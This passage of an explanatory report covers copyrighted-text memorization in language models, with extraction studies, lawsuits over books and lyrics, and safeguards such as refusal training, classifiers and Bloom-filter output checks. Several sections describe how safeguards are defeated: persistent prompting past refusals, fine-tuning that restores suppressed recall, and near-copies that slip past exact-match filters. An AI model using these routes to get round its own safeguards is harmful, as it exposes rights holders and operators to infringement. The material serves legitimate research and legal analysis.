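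A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words, more than GPT-4.1 reproduced from Harry Potter. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote its own version of the opening, in which the same characters meet the same monsters in the same forest. Near-verbatim recall doesn't count text like this, although copyright can protect more than exact wording.

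The researchers warn against reading the Harry Potter results as a ranking of the chatbots. They adjusted the settings separately for each chatbot to recover as much text as they could, and usually report a single run for each book. Changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly affected how much of the Harry Potter book they recovered from Gemini. They also used repeated attempts on only two of the chatbots. They recovered the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it may not have memorized more than the other models.

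The safeguards on these products were uneven. Refusal training blocked a plain request to two of the chatbots, but persistent attempts got past it. The researchers also encountered output filters, which did not prevent the long copies.

The researchers told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. At the end of the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Companies change their models and filters often, so the percentages describe these products as they were in late summer 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for the models that replaced them.

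### Memorized text that returns after further training

Many AI companies let customers train a model further on their own examples, for instance to teach it a firm's writing style. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that this can make a chatbot reproduce text that it otherwise would not. They further trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, on a creative-writing task. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not part of the further training. Each prompt summarized a passage and asked the model to write it out in the author's style, and they collected 100 answers to each prompt.

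The main measure is the share of a book's words that appear in any of these answers as part of a match of at least five consecutive words. Before further training, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% and never copied more than 26 words in a row. After further training on other books by the same author as the test book, the three models averaged about 35%. After further training only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the average was about 49% on books by other authors. The highest scores were around 85–90%, and the longest copied passages were more than 460 words long.

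These numbers mean something quite different from the similar-looking ones in the Books3 and chatbot studies. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the main measure invalid. Cooper, a co-author of both earlier studies, wrote the critique after people involved in or considering copyright lawsuits asked about using the criticized paper as evidence.

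Cooper's first objection is that five words are far short of the usual 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at about 37 words. People and models both produce phrases such as "two cups on the table" without copying them. Repeated attempts make coincidental matches more likely. If a model generates 100 answers for each passage in a book, the answers will contain about 100 times as much text as the book. A five-word match anywhere in that text counts, and it counts at every place in the book where the phrase appears.

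The prompts could also reveal some of the wording, because the summaries were about half as long as the passages and followed them sentence by sentence. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but a shorter phrase from the summary could still contribute to a match. Cooper also complained that the paper had no control experiments and did not report what the experiments cost. The paper now describes two controls using unrelated books and reports results well above the level expected from chance.

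The researchers' breakdown by match length shows how much the results depend on the five-word minimum. In the tests with Murakami's novels, 76.6% of the words counted as copied came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from matches of 50 words or more. Since about 49% of the text was counted as copied on average, matches of at least 50 words made up roughly 3% of the text. In the tests with other books by the same author, they made up less than 1%.

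For a few books, though, the models reproduced a large share of the text in long passages. After further training, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in stretches of 50 words or more, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Gemini reproduced 41.6% of *Sapiens* in this way. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine copies, and that further training can reveal text that a model memorized earlier. But Cooper disputes how much of a typical book the models can reproduce, and makes a strong case.

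The best evidence that refusals had hidden this text comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released its weights from before and after its chatbot training. On the five-word measure, the original model scored as high as 92.0%, with one copied passage of 2,680 words. The chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5% on the tested books. Further training on Murakami's novels raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Short matches inflate all these scores, but they can't easily explain such a large fall and recovery on the same books.

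The further training did not include the recovered books, so it could not have taught them to the models. Liu and colleagues recovered about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* after training the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, as they had with Murakami's. They recovered almost no long passages when they used simple computer-generated stories instead. They suggest that Woolf's novels were already in the models' training data, and that training on familiar text makes other memorized text easier to recover. The computer-generated stories also differ from novels in style, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

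The models often reproduced passages from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. With GPT-4o, these passages accounted for 39.9% of the copied stretches longer than 20 words. A summary is very unlikely to reveal the wording of a passage it doesn't describe, so Cooper's objection about the prompts applies less to these copies. They also mean that a customer who has trained a model to write fiction could receive someone else's paragraph without asking for it.

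Popular books came out more completely, and the three models tended to reproduce the same ones. Liu and colleagues think the companies trained on complete pirated copies, partly because 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or in Library Genesis, another pirate collection. They also searched two huge collections of web text for the longest passages. About 90% of those longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored differences in punctuation and capital letters. Most of these passages are therefore on the open web in some form, so the search is weaker evidence of pirated copies than the 90% figure alone would be.

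Google's output filter was one safeguard that still partly worked after the further training. It blocked some of Gemini's answers and lowered the model's scores for several books. Such a filter can block copied text even after the model has stopped refusing.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Richard Kadrey and other authors had brought over the training of Llama. The judge held that training on their books was fair use, but stressed that they had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their work. *Extracting books from production language models* notes that the plaintiffs had also not shown that Llama could output substantial copies of their books.

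The Books3 results may explain why the authors lacked this evidence. The models had memorized very little of most of the plaintiffs' books, and less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*. An exception is *We Were Eight Years in Power*, most of which Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce when the prompts were long enough. J.K. Rowling was not a party to the case, and a near-exact copy of the first Harry Potter book would have given the court quite different evidence.

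These differences also make it hard for authors to sue as a group. Members of a class action must share the same main legal and factual questions, but a model may have memorized one of an author's books and not another. The researchers think courts may well refuse to treat such claims together, which would leave each author to pay for tests like theirs.

A model that has memorized a book might itself legally be a copy of it, even if nobody ever extracts the text. The judge in *Kadrey* rejected the claim that Llama was an infringing work based on the plaintiffs' books. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) states that American courts have not yet decided whether a model contains a copy of the works it has memorized. In November 2025, a German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator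 Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images.

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think the question is difficult because a model's weights store relationships that might or might not produce the work, depending on the prompt and on chance. Copyright law has never had to decide whether something like that is a copy. They call their answer unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law, but think it is the most likely outcome under the current rules. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented Meta in *Kadrey* and other AI companies in similar cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

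Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, since six tokens and a short program are enough to extract it. It would probably not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems a straightforward case, because it produced three quarters of the Harry Potter book for $2.44 after a plain request. It is much less clear how a court would treat a book that comes out only after many refusals, or only after a customer has trained the model further. The cost of extracting the book would matter, which is one reason Cooper objected that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not report it.

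Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that models retain copies of works they trained on, and that these copies matter legally even if they are scattered through the weights. Copyright applies country by country, so a developer that trained a model lawfully in the United States could still be liable wherever it distributes the model. They think the English court might well have ruled the other way if it had seen evidence that the weights held copies.

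Liu and colleagues also think that weak safeguards could damage a developer's claim to fair use. When authors sued Google for scanning millions of books, they argued that hackers might steal the scans. The court was satisfied with Google's security and called the fear hypothetical. The US Copyright Office similarly said in May 2025 that effective safeguards against copied AI output count in a developer's favour. Liu and colleagues argue that developers can rely less on these safeguards if ordinary further training defeats them. Their evidence for this is strongest for the few books that the models reproduced in long passages.

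The stakes are highest for open-weight models because the developer releases the weights to the public. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B more than 105,000 times in May 2025 from one website alone. If the model counts as a copy of a Harry Potter novel and fair use does not protect it, each download could count as distributing the novel. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed, and a court could also order the destruction of the model. The Books3 researchers see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but they would not protect every open-weight model, since developers can choose training methods that make memorization much more likely.

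## Song lyrics: refusals and instructions in text chatbots

People ask chatbots for song lyrics more often than for the text of a novel. A whole song's lyrics fit in one answer, and popular songs appear on so many websites that a model is likely to memorize them. The requests are also easy to recognize, since most contain a song title or the word "lyrics". Lyrics are therefore a good test of safeguards that act on the request. Music publishers have sued Anthropic over lyrics in California, and a German collecting society has sued OpenAI over them in Munich.

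### How a chatbot declines

In refusal training, trainers pair requests for protected text with the kind of answer they want the model to give, then adjust its weights until a polite refusal becomes more probable than the first line of the song. The lyrics remain in the weights, so the model may still reproduce them if a user words the request so that the answer starts with something other than a refusal.

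A system instruction adds text before the user's message without changing the model's weights. The one Databricks published in 2024 for its open-weight model DBRX forbade song lyrics, poems and news articles, and told the model to send users to a shop or website for them. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison published notes on the instructions for Claude 4, including a leaked section on web search. That section banned lyrics in any form, even when Claude had found them on a web page, and limited other quotations to fewer than 15 words. An operator can rewrite such an instruction in minutes, but the model processes it as input, so a persistent user can sometimes override it.

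The only prompt filter among these safeguards is the request classifier, a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the user's message and estimates how likely it is to be a request for protected text. The operator sets a threshold and blocks any message that scores above it. A user who gets the chatbot to ignore its instructions still has to get past the classifier.

These safeguards all work best when the user openly asks for an existing song's lyrics. A request for a new song about heartbreak looks harmless, even if the model responds by reproducing an existing one. A model with refusal training might stop partway through, but a classifier that checks only the request cannot detect the copying.

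### Concord v. Anthropic

Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in October 2023. Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) names a dozen songs, including "American Pie", "Halo" and "Uptown Funk", and alleges that Claude would supply all or much of their lyrics on request. It also alleges that Claude copied lyrics when users asked for something else, such as chords or a short story in a songwriter's style.

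The case now covers 499 songs. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say their investigators asked Claude directly for the lyrics and got verbatim or near-verbatim copies for every song. They also cite Anthropic's own records, which, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), include lyrics that Claude produced in answer to translation questions, homework and requests for search-engine articles. A classifier trained to detect requests for lyrics could easily miss a request for help with homework.

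Anthropic released a dataset of the kind developers use to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. The publishers also allege that it contains requests for lyrics to songs in the lawsuit, and that Anthropic's reviewers chose the answers that got the words right and rejected those that got them wrong. A model trained on such choices learns to supply accurate lyrics, and refusal training then has to reverse this.

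On December 30, 2024, Anthropic agreed to a partial injunction, in which it stated that it already had "guardrails" against reproducing copyrighted works, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The agreement, which the court approved in January 2025, requires Anthropic to keep those guardrails and apply consistent ones to the input and output of new models. The description of the guardrails is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much they rely on refusal training, instructions or separate filters. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee denied the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction because money could make up for any harm (Music Business Worldwide gives this timeline).

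The two sides disagree about when Anthropic first used guardrails. The publishers say Anthropic added them only after the lawsuit (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The publishers list songs that Claude still reproduced after they sued, including "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". These examples show that the guardrails sometimes failed, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times they worked.

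### Counting lyrics in Claude's logs

Concord Music Group and Anthropic spent much of 2025 arguing over how many records to sample from Claude's logs. In their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers asked for 24.5 million records and Anthropic offered 1 million. Both sides calculated their sample sizes by assuming, as Anthropic had proposed, that 0.006% of all the records were relevant, but nobody had measured the actual share.

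For events this rare, the margin of error at 95% confidence, as a share of the estimate, is about

1.96 / √k,

where k is the number of relevant records in the sample. A sample of 1 million should contain about 60, which gives a margin of 25%. A sample of 24.5 million should contain 1,470, which gives 5%. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ordered 5 million, or about 300 relevant records, with a margin of about 11.3%, according to Midpage, a legal research site.

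That is enough to estimate how often people ask for lyrics, if the assumption is roughly right. It is much less useful for estimating how often the guardrails fail. If all 300 records were requests for lyrics and the guardrails missed one in 20, the sample would contain only 15 failures, and the margin of error would be about 50% of the estimated failure rate. It would be larger still for the publishers' own songs, which are a small part of the songs people ask about.

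The publishers alleged that "literally millions" of Claude records contain the word "lyric". This doesn't contradict a rate of 0.006%, because the total number of records could be very large and many people who use the word want help writing their own songs.

Anthropic also searched six months of logs for titles and lines from the songs in the lawsuit, and handed over about 15,000 more prompts with their outputs. This set should contain many more lyrics per record than the random sample, but it can't be used to estimate how often lyrics appear in ordinary use, because the search terms favored records with lyrics. Both sets include prompts from the publishers' investigators, who were trying to get lyrics.

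Anthropic wanted to know how often those investigators had failed. The publishers had handed over nearly 5,000 prompts and outputs that they planned to rely on, and said the rest was confidential legal work. In October 2025, van Keulen ordered them to disclose how many of their prompts were in the random sample, how many of these produced lyrics, and how many met a guardrail or otherwise failed. She reasoned that if the publishers cite guardrail failures, they must in fairness let Anthropic show "the number of times its guardrails did not fail" (quoted in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025)). In November she extended the order to the 15,000 records (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025)).

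These three numbers would give a useful success rate for determined investigators, but that rate would overstate how often ordinary users receive lyrics, just as Shan's tests of OpenAI's models overstated it for books. The joint statements include no results from either set.

The claim about all 499 songs in the publishers' motion also omits how many tries each song took. It would hold if the investigators got each song on the first try, in which case Claude would supply lyrics to almost anybody who asked. It would also hold if they needed 50 tries per song, in which case guardrails stopped 98% of the requests.

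### What the American court has decided

A safeguard that detects requests also creates a record of them, which caused legal trouble for Anthropic. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received a notice each time a user's request for lyrics triggered the guardrails, and that it studied cases in which the guardrails had failed. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), the court held that these allegations, if true, meant that Anthropic knew of specific infringements by its users. Anthropic denied them. The claims that depended on users' infringements are now being dropped from the case, and Anthropic says the publishers gave them up the night before it filed its own motion in April 2026.

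The remaining dispute over outputs is partly about who makes the copy. Anthropic argues that the person who types the prompt does, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The publishers reply that this would make users liable for lyrics they never asked for. Their reply is persuasive for the homework and chord requests, but less so when a user names a song and asks for every verse.

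Judge Lee heard both sides' motions on October 21, 2026. She appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be too, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She had not ruled by October 24. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A word-for-word copy a user requested, a copy nobody requested and a new song with borrowed lines raise different legal questions and call for different safeguards.

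The same publishers filed a second case in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed its claims in early November but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). BMG sued in March, and publishers belonging to Sony and Warner have since sued, also alleging that Claude can reproduce lyrics (Fortune, 2026).

### GEMA v. OpenAI

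GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, based its case against OpenAI on nine well-known German songs. They include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not dispute that it had used the lyrics in training (Klos, 2025).

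GEMA's prompts were simple. In the examples that Chambers gives, the user asks for the lyrics or chorus of a named song. GEMA did not give the model a long excerpt to continue, use a special setting or try to trick it.

On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA on nearly everything. It found that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA must identify the specific parts of the text stored in the model. It held that text can be fixed as numerical probabilities as well as in any other technical form, and it relied on the fact that the models produced the lyrics in response to simple questions. This reasoning is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's comparison of a model with a record.

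European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that the German version of this exception did not apply because the models kept the lyrics permanently, which goes beyond analysis (Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*).

The court also found that the answers themselves infringed copyright, even where they changed some words, because the original elements remained recognizable. It held OpenAI responsible, not the user, because the prompts were so simple. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces the court's reasoning that OpenAI had chosen the training data, built the models and run them, and so had largely determined what came out. Anthropic is asking Judge Lee to find the opposite. The Munich reasoning would be weaker for a user who had pasted in half a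 song and kept asking for the rest after several refusals.

GEMA won an injunction, a right to information, and damages. It lost only on the claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)).

The injunction bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics and from storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Refusals could satisfy the first part but not the second, because a model that refuses to output "Atemlos" still contains it. To comply fully, OpenAI would have to run the models elsewhere, get a licence, or remove the lyrics from the weights. Consistent refusals would also have made memorization much harder for GEMA to prove, because it did so by asking the models for the songs.

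The court only had to decide whether copying happened, and it found that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of these nine songs when simply asked for them. Because the sample was small and the plaintiff chose it, it can't show how often ChatGPT reproduces lyrics.

The ruling is not final. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The regional court saw no need to refer the case to the European Court of Justice, but pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there, C-250/25, which should clarify some of the same questions (European Audiovisual Observatory).

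### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that keep their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation.

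The code does not prescribe a method or set a maximum rate of copying, so a provider could try to comply through refusal training, filters or cleaner training data. But the commitment also applies when the provider supplies its model to another company. A system instruction is then a weak safeguard, since the other company will usually write its own, while refusal training is supplied with the model's weights.

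### How much refusals help, and what they block

Two benchmarks from 2024 compared safeguards directly, on models that are now old. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, by Wei, Shi and colleagues, introduced CoTaEval, which tests ways to stop a model from reproducing particular news articles and books. They compared system instructions, methods that intervene while the model is writing, and "unlearning", which tries to remove a text from the weights by further training. They also checked whether the model still knew the facts in the blocked texts, since copyright does not protect facts, and whether it had become slower or worse at other tasks. No method did well on every measure.

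*SHIELD*, by Liu, Sun and colleagues, tested models on copyrighted and public-domain books, poems and lyrics. Models often reproduced the copyrighted texts, and they reproduced substantially more when given prompts designed to get around refusals. Some models also refused to reproduce public-domain texts. The researchers proposed a system that detects a protected work, looks up its copyright status online, and tells the model to refuse if necessary. This should reduce wrongful refusals, but copyright status can vary by country. A song may be in the public domain in the United States but still protected in Germany, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

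Later evidence suggests that chatbot training can greatly reduce copying. Llama 3.1 405B copied far less from books after its chatbot training than before, though refusals may explain only part of the drop. Of the four production chatbots in the 2025 book tests, two refused plain requests and two complied. A company that trains its model to refuse can probably block most plain requests, but users can't assume every company has done this. Refusal training is much less effective against someone who keeps trying, as shown by the nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter* that Claude produced.

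Instructions look less dependable. In the experiment by Aerni and colleagues, prompts that discouraged copying did not prevent every long copy. But their tasks didn't ask for protected text, and an instruction that explicitly bans lyrics should work better when a user asks for them.

Some of the best measurements of classifiers come from research on blocking dangerous weapons information. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 prompts designed to get such information. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with classifiers on both the request and the answer. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance, and the computing required rose by about 24%. Lyrics may be harder to screen, because whether a request for a verse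 is lawful can depend on the song, the amount and the purpose.

Because requests for protected lyrics are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose that 60 requests in a million ask for protected lyrics, in line with Anthropic's planning figure, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It would block 57 requests correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. A teacher discussing a poem, or a fan who pastes in a verse to ask what it means, would run into the filter regularly, while people asking about spreadsheets would seldom notice it.

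A blanket ban on lyrics avoids hard judgments about copyright, but it also blocks "Amazing Grace", whose eighteenth-century words are out of copyright, and the two lines a critic needs for a review. This is a small nuisance for most people, who can quickly find lyrics on a licensed site. It is a greater loss for critics, teachers and translators, who want the lines explained as well as quoted, and whose use is often legal.

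## GitHub Copilot and filters that check the output

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers publish much of the world's open-source code, makes a coding assistant called Copilot that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. It is a different product from the Copilot chatbot in the newspaper lawsuits. Programmers who receive copied code usually haven't asked for it. GitHub can't tell from a half-finished file whether the next suggestion will copy someone else's work, so it checks the suggestion after the model has written it. Copying matters even when the code is free to use, because many open-source licences require credit or impose other conditions.

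### How often Copilot recited its training data

During Copilot's early development, nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work, and an engineer studied how often it quoted code from its training data. The results cover 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 "user weeks", each being one week of one person using Copilot for Python (GitHub, 2021).

A program first looked for suggestions that shared at least 60 consecutive "words" with the training data. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, but spaces, tabs and line breaks didn't. An average line of code has about ten such words, so the minimum was roughly six lines. If a suggestion continued something the programmer had already typed, the typed part counted towards the 60.

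The program found 473 suggestions, and the engineer sorted them by hand. Most were near-repeats of others. Of the 185 that remained, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that almost anyone would write the same way. That left 41 "recitations", or one in about 11,000 suggestions. A typical user would see one every ten weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

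All 41 passages appeared in at least ten files of the training data, and 35 appeared more than 100 times, which fits the GPT-Neo results on repetition. One was the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence that appeared in the training data over 700,000 times. Copilot mostly recited at the top of nearly empty files, which gave it little context. Students and hobbyists who start many small projects would therefore probably get more copied code than GitHub's employees, who mostly work in files that already contain code.

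The figure of 41 also depends on one engineer's judgment of what counts as a quotation. Without the manual sorting, the rate would be 0.1% of suggestions. GitHub's current documentation gives a match rate of "less than one percent", but this doesn't show that copying has increased, since the company now looks for shorter matches and counts boilerplate.

### Blocking a match or naming its source

In June 2022, GitHub gave users the option to block Copilot suggestions that match public code. Copilot compares the suggestion and the code around it with an index of public repositories, the online folders where GitHub's users keep their projects, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), a match has to be at least 150 characters long, ignoring whitespace, which is only a few lines of code.

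The 2021 study had instead recommended telling programmers when a suggestion is a quotation, so that they can credit the author, read the licence or decide not to use it. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) introduced a trial version of this, called code referencing, for users who allow matches. A notification shows the matching code, the repositories that contain it and their licences. The search covers billions of files and has to finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

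The notification may not identify the original author. GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, and the licence shown may belong to someone who also copied the code. Copilot checks only the suggestions that a user accepts in the editor, and doesn't recheck them after the user edits them.

Copilot's coding agent works through whole tasks in the background. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that the agent ignores the setting that blocks suggestions matching public code, and instead marks matching code in its log with a link to the source. An organization that has chosen to block public code can therefore still receive it from the agent, and will notice only if somebody reads the log.

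### How a Bloom filter works

Comparing every output with a huge collection of text, character by character, would take far too long. A company needs an index that points to particular files if it wants to name the source of a match. If it only needs to know whether a passage is on a list, it can use a Bloom filter, which uses much less memory.

A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. To add a passage, a program runs it through k hash functions. Each function turns the passage into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for the same passage. The program sets the bits at those k positions to 1 and doesn't keep the passage itself.

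To look up a new passage, the program calculates its k positions and reads the bits there. If any bit is 0, the passage isn't on the list, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the passage is probably on the list, but a combination of other passages may have set them. The filter therefore detects every stored passage but sometimes flags others by mistake.

The false-alarm rate is easy to estimate. Storing n passages means setting a bit kn times, and each time a particular bit has a 1/m chance of being the one. It is still 0 at the end with a probability of about e^(−kn/m). A false alarm requires all k positions to be 1, which happens at a rate of about

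(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With 10 bits per passage and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so slightly more than half of the bits are 1. The chance that seven positions all contain a 1 is 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%. A billion passages would take 1.25 gigabytes, regardless of their length.

A false-alarm rate of 0.8% per lookup can still be too high, because a filter makes many lookups for each answer. If it checks a 500-token answer at every token, it will raise about four false alarms. Doubling both the bits per passage and the number of hash functions reduces the rate to about 0.007%, so only about 3% of such answers would contain a false alarm. The filter could also act only when many overlapping passages match in a row.

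A filter that stores 10 bits per passage would need 1.25 terabytes to cover a trillion passages. OpenAI considers it infeasible to check every output against its full training data, so its filter covers only the sequences that its tests flagged. The filter always catches these, but it doesn't protect text that the tests missed. This could be a serious gap, since models produce some memorized passages only after a very long prompt or many attempts.

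### Why near-copies pass

Even with a complete list, a filter that looks only for exact matches can miss copies with a few small differences. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that an operator who blocks all exact copies may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

To test this, they built a very strict filter called MemFree decoding. Before the model adds a token, a program checks whether that token and the nine before it form a sequence in a Bloom filter. If they do, the model has to choose a different token. The Bloom filter held every ten-token sequence that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, GPT-Neo's 825-gigabyte training set. It took up 1.6 gigabytes and would have needed 40.5 gigabytes to include the rarer sequences.

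The researchers tried this on GPT-J, the largest GPT-Neo model, using passages from the Pile as prompts. The filter reduced the number of continuations the model reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to four, all of them too rare to be on the list.

MemFree almost eliminated copying by the usual measure, but some outputs were still obvious copies, and most needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to pass the filter. A filter that blocks ten-token sequences allows a model to copy nine tokens, change one, and copy nine more. With MemFree on, the outputs' average similarity to the originals stayed at around 0.6 for models of every size, on a scale where 1 means identical. This was a clear improvement for heavily repeated passages, but far from complete.

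Ippolito and colleagues also tested Copilot with its blocking option switched on. The filter stopped a direct attempt to get a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but other prompts produced nearly the same code. In some cases, the researchers weren't trying to get around the filter, but Copilot's output differed enough from the original to pass. These examples show that Copilot can copy code without matching it exactly. The researchers don't report a failure rate, so we can't tell how often an ordinary programmer receives a near-copy, and GitHub may have changed the filter since 2022.

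### Looser matching and rewriting

A Bloom filter can't detect near-copies directly, because changing one letter of a passage gives it completely different positions in the row. An operator can remove some differences before the lookup, for example by ignoring punctuation and capital letters as well as whitespace.

The filter can also store shorter sequences. Suppose a model copies 50 tokens but replaces five of them. The 45 unchanged tokens form at most six unbroken runs, so at least one run has eight tokens or more. A filter that looks for eight-token sequences will catch every such copy, wherever the changes are. But eight tokens is only a few words, and many harmless phrases are that long.

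Another approach counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original and flags anything below a limit. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) used a limit of five edits to measure copying from books. Some passages that the model had clearly memorized exceeded the limit because of differences in punctuation and formatting. A few outputs closely matched a different part of the book from the one the researchers were comparing them with. A filter that counts edits would therefore have to search whole works, which takes much more computation than a Bloom filter lookup.

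*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed rewriting copied text instead of blocking individual tokens. Its system, BloomScrub, waits until the model has finished an answer, then looks up every stretch of 25 characters in a Bloom filter and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If any quotation is too long, a second language model is told to rewrite the answer and reword the quoted parts, and the system checks the result again. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, the system can refuse to answer.

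The researchers tested this on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with a method adapted from the CoTaEval benchmark. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the articles so that it would copy them, then gave it the first 200 tokens of each. About 20% of its answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.0% for the *Times* articles and 0.1% for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The table shows the longest stretch, in characters, that any answer copied from the rest of its article.

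| Safeguard | *New York Times* | CNN and *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 314 |
| System instruction | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

The system instruction did not reduce worst-case copying, and on the second set of articles the longest copied passage was longer with the instruction than without it. With BloomScrub, the model answered factual questions on the articles about as well as before.

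When the researchers lowered the limit to 50 characters and allowed refusals, no answer in either test exceeded it. Because a Bloom filter never misses a stored passage, the system is guaranteed not to release a listed quotation longer than the limit. The guarantee covers only works on the list and matches that are exact apart from spacing, punctuation and capitals. A rewritten paragraph may still follow the original sentence by sentence, and Zhang and colleagues regard this kind of copying as an open problem.

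### Mathematical limits on copying

A different line of research tries to limit copying without a list of protected passages. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that has never had access to the work in question. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every output y,

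p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x).

Here p is the probability that the model produces y, and safe_C is the probability that the safe model does. Suppose a safe model needs 3 bits to predict each token of a novel. It then produces a particular 50-token passage with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. If k is 20, the real model's probability is at most 2⁻¹³⁰, which is still effectively zero.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the probabilities up so that they add to 1. A novel that one model has memorized gets a very low probability from the other, so the combined model almost never produces it. Another method filters the output of an ordinary model, discarding an answer and generating a new one if the ordinary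 model gives the answer more than 2ᵏ times the probability that at least one of the two models gives it.

Both methods depend on keeping each work in one half of the data, which is hard for widely quoted books. If both halves contain the same famous passage, both models may memorize it and assign it a high probability, so the lower of the two probabilities will still be high.

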